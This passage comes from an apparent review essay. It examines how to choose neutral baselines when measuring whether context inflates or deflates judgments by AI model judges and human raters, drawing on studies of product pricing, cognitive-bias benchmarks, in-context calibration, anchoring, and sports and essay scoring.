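| 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.47 | Both settings inflate, wearer has no effect |

The yard is a case of contrast only in the last account. In the others, it either has no effect on the price or lowers it from a level that the wearer had raised.

Claude's result is open to the same doubt. Its yard-to-flat ratio of 0.99 could reflect two effects that cancel rather than no effect. If a wearer raised Claude's price by 70%, the yard must have cut it by about 42% to bring it back to $19. Compared with its price for the necklace on a plainly dressed wearer, Claude would then inflate and deflate by similar proportions, and would no longer be the clear example of one-sided inflation. The flat photograph is still the right comparison for a seller choosing between laying the necklace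 on a table and wearing it, but not for finding out how clothes and backgrounds affect the price.

A much larger study, *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. Kolli and colleagues generated 500 synthetic portraits and edited one feature at a time, such as the hair, glasses or clothes. Six models then chose between pairs of words for each picture, such as wealthy or poor and honest or fraudulent. The score for an edit is the change in the share of favourable choices compared with the unedited portrait of the same person. That portrait is a proper neutral baseline for glasses or a beard, but it shows only head and shoulders, while the pictures with edited clothing show the whole body. Kolli and colleagues warn readers to keep this difference in mind.

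They report that age amplifies the effect of clothes, because every style raised the scores of elderly faces more than those of young ones. Since casual clothing also appears in full-body pictures, one can use it as a second baseline and subtract its score from the others:

| Style | Baseline | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart casual | Portrait | +0.082 | +0.126 | +0.173 |
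| Smart casual | Casual clothes, full body | +0.061 | +0.072 | +0.076 |
| Business | Portrait | +0.085 | +0.126 | +0.163 |
| Business | Casual clothes, full body | +0.064 | +0.072 | +0.066 |
| Streetwear | Portrait | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| Streetwear | Casual clothes, full body | −0.088 | −0.076 | −0.080 |

Most of the age difference disappears, so it seems to come from something all the clothing pictures share. The full-body view is an obvious candidate. Streetwear's effect on judgments of elderly people also changes direction, from slight inflation relative to the portrait to clear deflation relative to casual clothes. Casual clothes may not be perfectly neutral either, but those pictures at least have the same framing as the other clothing pictures.

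They also found that worn or distressed clothing moved judgments 1.38 times as much as formal clothing did, with median shifts of 0.167 and 0.121, and this result probably holds up better. Casual clothes scored above the portrait in every age group, so using them as the baseline would shrink the gain from formal clothing and enlarge the loss from worn clothing. Deflation therefore seems larger than inflation for these social judgments, whereas three of Lee's four models didn't clearly lower the necklace's price in the yard. The shifts also varied with the person. For thin people, business clothes raised scores by 0.094 and worn clothes lowered them by 0.182, while for obese people the figures were 0.167 and 0.137. The gap between business and worn clothes was similar in both groups, at 0.276 and 0.304, but the larger shift was a loss for thin people and a gain for obese people.

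Lee's photographs also change clothes, background and lighting together, so even a better baseline wouldn't show whether the blazer or the panelled wall raised the price. Image editing could separate these effects. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from 48 real photographs of people at work and changed only the apparent race and gender of the face, keeping the clothing, background, pose and lighting. They checked the 480 edited pictures and found the intended race and gender in 97.9% of them. For the necklace, an experimenter could put the formal clothes in the recycling yard and the casual clothes in front of the wall. Together with the two originals, these pictures would cover every combination of clothes and background. The experimenter would also have to check that the editing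 software hadn't altered the necklace, since even a slightly shinier chain would be a different target.

The study is also limited to one necklace and one wearer, though other evidence suggests that at least the upward shift also occurs with other products. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) searched for edits to 100 product photographs that made vision-language models choose a product more often without changing the product itself. They did the same for houses, hotels and job candidates. Effective product edits included moving the item into a lifestyle setting and adding people. Even a simple request to make the image more appealing raised the probability of selection by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 compared with the original photograph.

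That search kept the edits that helped, so it provides little evidence about settings that lower a judgment. It also measured pairwise choices, which don't show whether the model rated one option lower or the other higher. If an original wins only 30% of its comparisons, the model may still rate it the same as before but rate the alternatives higher.

### Conditions without a flat photograph

Lee used the neutral photograph in the main comparison but not in several of the others. In one of those, Lee gave the models a written description of the setting instead of an image. All six models priced the necklace higher with the formal description than with the yard description, by factors of 2.2 to 3.9, so the effect doesn't require a picture. But there was no neutral description, so we can't tell whether the formal words raised the price or the yard words lowered it.

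The flat photograph isn't a sound baseline for the text. GPT-5.6 and Grok had formal-to-yard ratios of 1.33 and 1.23 with images and at least 2.2 with text, so the descriptions clearly affected them differently from the photographs. Perhaps a model relies more on the setting when it has no image of the chain. The yard, which raised their prices in a photograph, may even have lowered them in the text. About ten more sessions per model, with the necklace described on a plain surface or with no setting, would have settled this.

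Lee also tried telling the models to ignore clothing and setting. Claude's formal-to-yard ratio fell from 3.32 to 2.58, the only significant change among the models. On a logarithmic scale, the instruction removed about a fifth of the gap. Lee didn't show the flat photograph with this instruction, so the fall has at least two possible explanations. Claude may have lowered its formal price from $63 to about $49 and kept the yard price at $19, which would mean the instruction partly corrected the inflation. Or it may have kept the formal price at $63 and raised the yard price to about $24, which would mean the instruction removed no inflation from the formal photograph and added some to the yard photograph. The flat price from the main comparison can't show which happened, because the instruction might change that price too.

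For GPT-5.6 and Grok, the formal-to-yard ratio is a poor test of any remedy, because the gap between the two prices is already small and most of the inflation is common to both photographs. If an instruction made both of GPT-5.6's prices $53, the ratio would fall to 1, but the necklace would still be priced 70% higher than when it lies flat. An instruction that lowered both prices by the same proportion would be an improvement, but it would leave the ratio unchanged.

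Telling the models that the photograph came from a company website or a personal account made no significant difference. The sessions with two photographs also left out the flat one, so they can measure only a gap.

The models' own accounts don't show whether the outfits inflated or deflated the prices. Lee asked afterwards whether a different outfit would have changed the price. Claude answered yes in all 24 sessions, GPT-5.6 in 69% and GPT-4o in 18%. The question came after a message that revealed the facts of the case, which may have prompted some of these answers. Lee doesn't treat them as evidence of what drove the prices, and a yes is compatible with inflation, deflation or both.

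Changing the pictures instead of the instructions leads to the same difficulty. Cherep and colleagues had one model even out the irrelevant features of two images before another model chose between them. After three rounds, the choices between original and optimised pictures were closer to even, but not all the way, and they had become less consistent when the order of the pictures changed. For the necklace, this procedure could replace the panelled wall with a plain background or add a panelled wall to the yard photograph. Either change would close the gap between the two prices, with Claude's price settling at about $19 for the plain background or $63 for the panelled wall.

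## What can serve as a neutral baseline

Lee's flat photograph left out the wearer along with the outfit, so it suited only some questions about the necklace. Every baseline has this limitation. An experimenter can give the judge no context, bland content in the same format, a balanced mix of high and low content, or irrelevant filler, or average the judgments over many contexts. These choices answer different questions, and a context can raise a score relative to one baseline but not another.

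Suppose an AI judge marks short stories out of 10 and gives one story 7.0 when it follows an excellent one in the conversation. The table shows invented scores for the same story under each baseline.

| Baseline | What comes before the story | Question it answers | Score | Shift of the 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | Nothing | Is it better to follow the excellent story or to stand alone? | 6.5 | +0.5 |
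| Same format, bland content | An average story | What difference does the earlier story's excellence make? | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| Balanced mix | One excellent and one poor story | Does a one-sided history differ from an even one? | 7.3 | −0.3 |
| Irrelevant filler | A bus timetable of the same length | Does it matter that the earlier text is a story? | 6.8 | +0.2 |
| Average over many contexts | Each of 50 competition entries, in separate runs | Is the excellent story better to follow than a typical entry? | 7.2 | −0.2 |

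The 7.0 is inflated relative to the no-context and filler baselines, and deflated relative to the other three. An author who can ask for the story to be marked alone needs the no-context baseline, which shows that following the excellent story raises the score by half a point. An organiser who always marks the entries in one long conversation can't offer that option, so the useful baseline is the score when an average story takes the excellent one's place. Against that baseline, the excellent story lowers the score by 0.6 points.

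A baseline that averages a judge's scores over many contexts depends on which contexts the experimenter samples, and it can't reveal a shift that all of them share. If the average covers only the high and low contexts, the baseline is their midpoint. Both shifts then equal half the gap by definition, so every judge appears to inflate and deflate scores equally.

### Presence and content effects

The no-context and bland baselines are most informative together. Write J(t, ∅) for the judgment without context, J(t, b) for the judgment with bland content and J(t, c) for the judgment in the context under study. Then

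presence effect = J(t, b) − J(t, ∅),

content effect = J(t, c) − J(t, b),

and the two add up to the total effect, J(t, c) − J(t, ∅). For the short story, the presence effect is +1.1, the content effect is −0.6 and the total is +0.5. A study without the bland condition would report a modest inflation and miss two larger effects in opposite directions.

For a high and a low context in the same format, let P be the presence effect and C_H and C_L the two content effects. The common shift from the no-context baseline is then

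m = P + (C_H + C_L)/2.

It equals the presence effect only when the two content effects are equal and opposite.

The split also depends on the bland content, so an error in choosing it moves part of the effect from one component to the other. If a different average story had led to a score of 7.2, the presence effect would be +0.7 and the content effect −0.2, with the same total of +0.5.

### Eight models with and without a neutral message

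*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) applied this design to eight models. It used scenarios from a cognitive bias benchmark to test nine biases, including anchoring, loss aversion and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). Each scenario has a control wording and a wording meant to elicit the bias, and the bias score compares a model's answers to the two. The models answered both wordings with no earlier user message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message expressing one of the nine biases. Pairing every tested bias with every user bias gave 81 combinations of 300 rows each, or 24,300 rows. A language model wrote the messages, and three other models checked that each biased message sounded natural and clearly expressed the intended bias.

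The three message columns give the average absolute value of the bias score. In each row, apart from rounding, adding the presence effect to the no-message value gives the neutral-message value, and adding the content effect to that gives the biased-message value.

| Model | No message | Presence effect | Neutral message | Content effect | Biased message | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
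| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | 0.436 | −0.035 | 0.401 | +0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | 0.485 | −0.039 | 0.446 | +0.022 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | 0.293 | +0.037 | 0.330 | −0.064 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | 0.397 | −0.020 | 0.378 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | 0.458 | +0.009 | 0.467 | +0.034 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | 0.414 | −0.007 | 0.407 | +0.040 |
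| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | 0.488 | −0.018 | 0.470 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.342 | +0.058 | 0.400 | −0.028 | 0.372 | +0.030 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, a neutral message alone increased the average size of the bias by about a quarter, and a biased message increased it by less. Without the neutral condition, users' biased reasoning would appear to make this model more biased, when most of the increase comes from having a conversation at all. In GPT-4o the two effects cancel, so a study without the neutral condition would find no change in bias. Both effects had the opposite sign in Claude-3.5-Haiku, where any message reduced the bias, and a biased message reduced it less than a neutral one.

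Users also didn't seem to pass on their particular bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average content effect was −0.020 when the message expressed the bias under test and −0.026 when it expressed a different one, and the difference was not significant.

In both conversation conditions, the model receives the scenario in two parts and writes a short reply to the user before it decides, so the presence effect here includes the influence of these steps as well as that of the message. Because the reply can differ after a biased message, the content effect includes the influence of the model's own words. Weerasekara and colleagues used only one neutral message per scenario and repeated it for all nine user biases, so the 24,300 rows contain at most 2,700 separate tests of the presence effect.

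More importantly, all three effects are differences in the absolute size of a bias, so they don't show which way any answer moved. Yasseri and Reher's measures of anchoring have the same limitation. The bias score itself also uses absolute distances from reference answers. Suppose the reference answer is 50 for both wordings and the model answers 52 to the control wording. An answer of 40 to the other wording then produces the same bias score as an answer of 60, so a message that moved the answer from 60 to 40 would appear to have no effect.

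An appendix describes a simpler score: 0 for the unbiased option, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 1 for the biased one. A rise in that score would at least mean more biased choices. But the biased choice is a low number when the model estimates how long a task will take and a high number when a vivid example makes an event seem likely, so an average over such scenarios can't show whether the answers were inflated or deflated.

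All eight models date from 2024, so current judges may behave differently. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that Claude-3.5-Haiku's pattern comes from the way Anthropic trained it, which is hard to test with only one Anthropic model. The experiment's most useful result is that a neutral message can have a larger effect than the bias a researcher set out to study.

### Estimating a model's lean with an empty input

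*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to use a neutral input, testing GPT-3 as a text classifier with a few labelled examples in the prompt. One prompt contained a negative and a positive comment about films, followed by "N/A" in place of the text to classify. An unbiased model would presumably rate "N/A" as 50% Positive, but GPT-3 rated it 61.8% Positive.

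Their method, *contextual calibration*, divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label gets for the empty input, then picks the label with the larger result. If GPT-3 rates a text 60% Positive, the calibrated scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the verdict changes to Negative. With two labels, the method moves the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on some tasks.

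The neutral baseline used so far keeps the target and replaces the context, whereas Zhao and colleagues did the opposite. Their 61.8% therefore combines GPT-3's general preference for the word "Positive" with the influence of the two examples. Separating the two effects would also require GPT-3's answer to "N/A" without any examples. If that answer were 55% "Positive", the examples would account for the other 6.8 points, at least for an empty target.

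*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method assumes an empty input should give every label the same probability. This assumption seems reasonable for sentiment but wrong for many AI judges. A blank exam answer should fail, so adjusting a judge until it passes half of all blank answers would make it far too lenient.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, that "empty" inputs have biases of their own. They tested the model GPT-J on a nearly balanced set of tweets labelled as hateful or neutral. Random English words produced no bias toward either label, but random words from the tweets produced a 95% probability of "hate". Calibrating with "N/A" lowered GPT-J's average F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 56.0 to 30.9 across three tweet tasks without examples in the prompt. Calibrating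 with random words from the tweets raised it to 65.9 instead.

An empty input can suggest an answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examines a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, and the model leans toward saying that the sentence answers the question. Zhou and colleagues instead subtract the model's average score over a batch of real inputs. This avoids artificial text but makes the baseline depend on the batch. If 90% of the texts in a batch are truly positive, subtracting the average will turn some correct positive verdicts into negative ones.

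Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, compared these methods on 45 cases in which small models gave most texts the same label. They point out that each method subtracts a different reference point from the log-odds of the two labels. Content-free inputs restored a reasonable balance of labels in 16 cases, and the batch average did so in all 45. This measure favours the batch average, because half the texts belonged to each class and subtracting an average tends to leave about half the scores above zero. Accuracy is a better test, and the batch average restored it in 36 cases.

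Guo and Yuan also subtracted the no-context baseline, J(t, ∅), which is the model's score for the same text with no examples in the prompt. This corrected only four cases. But a baseline can be good for measuring a shift without being good for correcting a verdict. Subtracting J(t, ∅) removes both the model's lean and everything it could tell about the text without examples, leaving only what the examples added.

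### If no context is truly neutral

These leans support the broader objection that no context is truly neutral, so any measured direction depends on an arbitrary choice. Fillers, for example, are not interchangeable, although the evidence here concerns accuracy rather than the direction of a score. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model scored 59.1% on a multiple-choice test without filler, 57.5% when neutral text brought the prompt to 4,096 tokens (word pieces), and 36.0% when whitespace was used instead. At 2,048 tokens, whitespace had no such effect. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also found harm from whitespace, although it improved one model's results on a maths test. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), by contrast, padding marked as irrelevant made little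 difference.

A balanced context isn't necessarily neutral either. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 strongly favoured "Negative" after two positive examples followed by two negative ones, and Temkit found that even a balanced history of verdicts shifted judges toward "no".

An experimenter can answer the objection by using two or more baselines, checking whether they agree, and reporting the range when they don't. If a score lies above all the baselines or below all of them, the direction of the shift doesn't depend on which one is chosen. In the short-story example, the shift after the excellent story ranges from −0.6 to +0.5, so its direction depends on the baseline. If the story scored 5.9 after a poor one, that would be deflation by every baseline, of between 0.6 and 1.7 points.

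*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) provides data for a real test. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, saw four example verdicts and then accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. The researchers kept the same 200 answers from each of two datasets and changed only the examples. Two of the example sets were balanced, so each can serve as a baseline.

| Accept and reject verdicts in the examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
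|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of each, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Mostly accepting examples inflated the acceptance rate by about 31 points on NExT-QA and by 17 to 21.5 points on MSVD-QA, depending on the baseline. With mostly rejecting examples, the rate shifted by +2.5 to +3 points on NExT-QA and by −2 to +2.5 points on MSVD-QA, so there is no sign of deflation. The main weakness is that only one set of examples was mostly accepting, and it also had a different mix of question types.

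A no-example baseline would have made the deflation look greater. In a larger run on MSVD-QA, the judge accepted 77.7% of answers without examples, about 67% with balanced examples, and 66.4% with examples that were mostly rejections. The mostly-rejection examples appear to lower acceptance by about 11 points compared with no examples, but by only about one point compared with balanced ones. The model that wrote the answers also saw the examples in that run, so part of the drop may come from changes in the answers.

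Weerasekara and colleagues' results show the same dependence. In six of the eight models, the average bias after a biased message lies between the two baselines, and in GPT-4o it equals the lower one. Only in DeepSeek-V3 is it above both, and that model's content effect was not significant. Averaging the two baselines would be a mistake, because the difference between them is the presence effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, their average is 0.393, close to the 0.401 after a biased message, so using it as the baseline would hide both effects.

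Two bland messages used as baselines are meant to measure the same shift, so any difference between their results reflects error in the choice of message. A baseline with no context measures a different shift from a bland message, so an experimenter should report both shifts and say which baseline each one uses.

Using several bland contexts also reduces the error. Let τ be the standard deviation between the judge's average scores in different bland contexts, and s the standard deviation between repeated runs in the same one. With k contexts and n runs in each, the variance of the baseline is

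τ²/k + s²/(kn).

If τ is 0.4 and s is 1, 100 runs with one bland story give a standard error of 0.41, while ten runs with each of ten stories give 0.16. Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four sets of examples. In their tests with a single example, results varied by up to 18 points depending on which example they chose.

Agreement between baselines can mislead if they share a flaw. Guo and Yuan found that content-free inputs and an alternative based on an empty prompt repaired the same 16 cases, because both came from the same biased family of prompts. Their agreement therefore provided almost no independent confirmation. An experimenter can also make any result look uncertain by adding a strange baseline, such as several pages of whitespace. It is safer to choose the baselines before collecting the scores, and to include at least two that are unlikely to fail for the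 same reason.

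## When context attracts a human judgment and when it repels it

A neutral baseline shows which way a context moved a judgment, but not why. Social psychologists have studied that question in people for decades. One early finding was that a context close to the target tends to attract the judgment, while a remote one tends to repel it.

### Near and remote anchors

Sherif and colleagues varied this distance in their weight-lifting experiment. Six students made 300 judgments per session of weights from 55 to 141 grams. The first session had no anchor. Each of the next nine used a different anchor, which the students had to call a 6, the top category. The anchors ranged from 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the series, to 347 grams. The 141-gram anchor shifted judgments upward, toward itself, while more distant anchors tended to shift them downward.

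Two small follow-ups with light anchors, one with four people and the other with three, found the same reversal. The four people sorted weights of 75 to 141 grams. Anchors of 75 and 71 grams lowered their judgments, while anchors further below the series raised them, though this contrast was weaker than in the main experiment.

The session without an anchor always came first, so practice could explain some of the difference between it and the later sessions. Practice can't easily explain the reversal, because the anchors came in a haphazard order. The instruction is a bigger problem, because someone who has to call 347 grams a 6 will probably give 141 grams a lower number, even if it feels as heavy as before. Some of the contrast may therefore be a change in how the students used the scale.

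The experiment also doesn't give a general distance at which attraction turns into repulsion. Sherif and colleagues expected the turning point to depend on the range of the series, so it would differ between weights of 400 to 800 grams and weights of 500 to 700 grams, even though the midpoint is the same.

A similar reversal occurs when the context is only an idea. Herr, Sherman and Fazio (1983) had people think about animals of a certain size and then judge the size of invented animals in what seemed to be a separate study. Those who had thought about extremely small animals judged the invented ones to be larger than did those who had thought about extremely large ones. This is contrast, though the comparison doesn't show which group caused it. Thinking about moderately small or large animals produced assimilation. *Consequences of Priming* (1986) reports that examples of moderately hostile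 people also led to assimilation in judgments of someone else's hostility, while examples of extremely hostile people led to contrast.

It probably mattered that the animals were invented. Nobody knows how big an invented animal is, so the judge has to fill in the answer. Bless and Schwarz describe research in which people resolve such ambiguity with the applicable idea that comes to mind most easily, which produces assimilation. People have much less to fill in when they judge the size of a horse, but a horse can still look small next to an elephant. Ambiguity should therefore matter more for assimilation than for contrast.

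### Including the context or excluding it

The same context can attract one judgment and repel another, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Schwarz and Bless's *inclusion/exclusion model* explains this by how the judge uses the context.

According to the model, a judge forms two mental representations on the spot: one of the target, and one of a standard to compare it with. Both draw on whatever comes to mind most easily. The judge ignores anything clearly unrelated to the task and, in effect, asks three questions about the rest:

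1. Did this come to mind because of the target, or because of some irrelevant influence?
2. Does it describe the target?
3. Is it appropriate to use in this conversation? People tend to leave out what they have already told the same listener, for example.

If information passes all three tests, the judge includes it in their representation of the target, and the judgment moves toward it (assimilation). If it fails any test, the judge excludes it, which can move the judgment away from it (contrast) in two ways. In *subtraction*, the judge leaves a good or bad feature out of the representation of the target, which affects only that target. In *comparison*, the judge uses the excluded information as part of the standard, which affects every target judged against that standard.

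Suppose a critic rating a restaurant remembers its superb bread. If the critic counts the bread as part of the meal, the rating goes up. If the bread came from the bakery next door, the critic may leave it out and rate the rest of the meal lower, which is subtraction. If the critic also starts to expect food as good as that bread, the critic will rate every restaurant on the street lower, which is comparison.

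The model also predicts that one extreme example has less influence on a standard that already includes many other examples. One superb loaf, for instance, matters less if the critic remembers ten other dishes.

Some experiments kept the context and target the same and changed only how people grouped them. In one that Bless and Schwarz describe, the context was Richard von Weizsäcker, a highly respected German president. Some people had to name the party he had belonged to for more than 20 years, and others had to name the office that set him apart from party politics. The first group then rated his party more favourably than the second did. *Context effects in political judgement* reports this work, with 146 students in its first experiment and 32 in its second.

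In another experiment, people rated a bottle of wine that they saw with a lobster, cigarettes and a TV guide. Some first had to say which products were food, which grouped the wine with the lobster. Others had to say which products a shop must sell quickly, which grouped the lobster with the TV guide and left the wine with the cigarettes. People rated the wine higher when the question had grouped it with the lobster, and a control group that got no question fell in between. The control group also saw the lobster and cigarettes, so it is a baseline only for the grouping, and the two products together might have raised or lowered everyone's rating.

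### How a scandal lowered and raised trust

*Scandals and the public's trust in politicians* (Bless and Schwarz, 1991) is the best-known test of the model. The participants were 32 students in Mannheim who had no party preference. Half were first asked to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal that somewhat resembled Watergate. The other half served as a baseline without the context and got that question only at the end. Everyone rated the trustworthiness of politicians in general and of three named politicians who had played no part in the affair, on a scale from 1 to 11. Half the students gave the general rating first, and the rest rated the named politicians first.

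| Rating | Without the scandal question | After the scandal question | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians in general, rated first | 5.0 | 3.4 | −1.6 |
| Named politicians, rated first | 4.9 | 5.6 | +0.7 |
| Politicians in general, rated second | 4.1 | 5.5 | +1.4 |
| Named politicians, rated second | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The disgraced politicians are a low context for trustworthiness. In the first ratings, thinking of them lowered trust in politicians in general, which is deflation by assimilation, and raised trust in the three named politicians, which is inflation by contrast. According to the model, the difference depends on whether the target includes the disgraced politicians. They belong to "politicians in general", so people included them when judging that target. None of them was one of the three named politicians, so people could only use them as a standard of comparison, which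 made the named politicians look better.

In the second ratings, both shifts reversed. Bless and Schwarz attribute this to people basing their second answer on their first. Someone who had just called three politicians fairly trustworthy concluded that politicians in general were fairly trustworthy too.

When the two orders are averaged, the scandal question lowers trust in politicians in general by only 0.1 and raises trust in the named ones by only 0.1. A pollster who randomised the order of the questions and reported only the averages would conclude that the scandal made no difference.

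The baseline also needs to have the ratings in the same order. Without the scandal question, each rating was 0.9 points lower when it came second. Comparing the 5.5 in the third row with the 5.0 in the first would give a shift of only +0.5, but the matched comparison gives +1.4.

Each group had only eight students, so these results need support from elsewhere, especially the rise in trust in the named politicians (p < .08). The paper's statistics for that rise also look inconsistent. It gives a test statistic, F, of 4.45 for the fall of 1.6 points and 3.60 for the rise of 0.7. If the groups are the same size and the tests share an error term, F is proportional to the square of the difference, so the rise should have an F of about 0.9. The test or the averages for the named politicians may contain a mistake.

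A later study, *Reducing context effects by adding context information* by Bless, Igou and colleagues, did find the same pattern. Thinking of an untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians in general and raised trust in other specific politicians. Both effects shrank when people had more politicians in mind, as the model predicts.

*How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* (von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes, 2020) surveyed the same voters before and just after a major scandal broke late in an election campaign. Among supporters of the candidate involved, those who knew a lot about the scandal came to trust other politicians less. The earlier survey provides a baseline, but other events in the campaign could also have changed trust between the two surveys. *When political expertise moderates the impact of scandals on young adults' judgments* (Régner and Le Floch, 2005) examined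 whether the direction of a scandal's effect depends on how much people know about it.

### Looking for similarities or differences

A second theory, *selective accessibility*, began as an explanation of anchoring. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. They suggest that people answer this by considering whether the gate might be 150 metres tall, which brings to mind facts that fit a tall gate. When people then estimate the height, those facts are still the easiest to recall, so the estimate is too high.

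To test this, they gave 32 students an anchor for one dimension of the gate or of Cologne Cathedral. Half of the students then estimated the same dimension, and half estimated a different one, such as the gate's width after a question about its height. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations for the same dimension but only 0.24 for a different one. If the number itself attracted the estimate, changing the dimension shouldn't have made so much difference.

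We can't tell from this experiment whether the high anchor or the low one was responsible. The average score for the same dimension after the low anchor was −0.55, but this doesn't by itself show deflation. The zero point is the average of all the anchored estimates, so a strong effect of the high anchor would make the low group's score negative even if the low anchor did nothing. Strack and Mussweiler chose the anchors using answers from a separate group of 28 people who saw no anchors, and could also have used those answers as the baseline.

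A further study found contrast when the first question was about an object sufficiently different from the one in the second. *Comparison processes in social judgment* (Mussweiler, 2003) extended the theory to cover both assimilation and contrast. In this theory, people mostly find the evidence they look for, which is a kind of confirmation bias. A judge who tests whether the target is similar to the standard therefore finds mostly similarities and moves the judgment toward the standard, while one who tests whether the two differ finds mostly differences and moves it away.

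Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, tested this with exam marking. People first did a seemingly unrelated task that got them to look for either similarities or differences. They then marked two students in turn, the first of whom did either well or badly. Looking for similarities made assimilation more likely and looking for differences made contrast more likely, although assimilation was stronger across the three experiments.

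### Gymnasts, divers and essays

Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, looked for the same effect in professional judging. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnasts tended to get higher scores when the previous gymnast had scored well. In follow-up experiments, the researchers varied how alike two gymnasts seemed, for instance by giving them the same or different nationalities. According to the summary in Kramer (2017), *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, scores moved toward the previous gymnast's when the two seemed alike (assimilation) and away from it when they seemed different (contrast).

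The Olympic result has not held up well. The gymnasts' order in 2004 wasn't random, so the result may reflect strong gymnasts following other strong gymnasts. Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, analysed finals from 18 tournaments between 2009 and 2017 in which the organisers drew lots for the order. Across 1,254 routines, when the previous gymnast's score was one standard deviation higher, the next gymnast's score was 0.013 standard deviations lower on average. The 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.04, so any effect in either direction is probably very small. An earlier study of the 2009 World Championships also found no effect of the previous score. These results don't contradict the follow-up experiments, which manipulated similarity directly, but they suggest that such effects are weak or absent among trained judges in real finals.

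Kramer examined 3,872 scores from synchronised diving at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics and concluded that the judges mostly showed contrast. Within rounds, the correlations between each judge's successive scores ranged from −0.36 to about zero across the eight events. Over a whole event, the correlations were positive, which looks like assimilation, but divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and get lower scores, so high scores tend to follow high ones early on and low scores follow low ones later.

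That conclusion is also doubtful. Each round has eight dives, and if one scores above the round's average, the other seven must on average score below it. In a random order, the correlation between neighbouring scores should be about −1/7, or −0.14, even if the judges ignore the previous dive. The eight within-round correlations average −0.21, which isn't far from that. The order of the divers also stays the same throughout an event, so a weak pair that happens to follow a strong one does so in every round. The data contain only eight random orders, and a few unlucky draws could account for the remaining difference.

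Studies of essay marking also disagree about the direction. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes an early experiment that found contrast, with students giving the same mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. It reports evidence of assimilation in its own data, and notes that most of the early raters were inexperienced and marked only a few essays.

### Correcting for the context

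People may also notice a context and try to undo its influence. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, 83 students did a task that brought certain character traits to mind, then judged a person whose behaviour had both good and bad sides. Their judgments moved toward those traits (assimilation) unless the experimenters had reminded them of the task, in which case their judgments moved away (contrast).

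One of two explanations that Bless and Schwarz discuss is Martin's *set/reset model*, in which people who notice the influence try to exclude the ideas that the earlier task brought to mind. They can't easily separate those ideas from their own reaction to the person, so they exclude too much and their judgment ends up on the other side of the baseline.

The *flexible correction model* of Wegener and Petty places the correction at the end. People ask themselves how the context might have biased them and adjust their answer accordingly, so the result depends on their beliefs about the bias. Write b for the bias that the context really caused and e for the bias that the judge believes it caused. If N is the neutral baseline, the corrected judgment is

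J = N + b − e,

and the shift from the baseline is b − e. Suppose a high context raised a score by 1 point. A judge who believes the bias was 0.6 points will still score 0.4 too high, so some assimilation remains. A judge who believes it was 1.5 will score 0.5 too low. That is *overcorrection*, and it turns assimilation into contrast.

Overcorrection can also turn contrast into assimilation. Bless and Schwarz imagine someone who has just rated the weather in Hawaii and would now give the American Midwest a 3. This person suspects that Hawaii made the Midwest look worse and raises the rating to 5. If the rating would have been 4 without Hawaii, a 1-point contrast has become a 1-point assimilation. A context that had no effect (b = 0) can also cause a shift if the judge corrects for it.

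Being aware of a context doesn't always lead to contrast. People in survey interviews, for example, usually remember the previous question, but their answers don't reliably contrast with it. Bless and Schwarz argue that people correct for an influence only if they regard it as unwanted, and in a normal conversation it makes sense to use what came before. Correction may also be too weak. According to *Anchoring effect*, people's estimates typically assimilate to an anchor even when they deliberately try to resist it. Effort may matter as well. Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1997), in *Context Effects at Encoding and Judgment in Consumption Settings*, propose that assimilation happens spontaneously as consumers take in information about a product, and examine how the result depends on people's mental resources.

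### Which experiments can tell the theories apart

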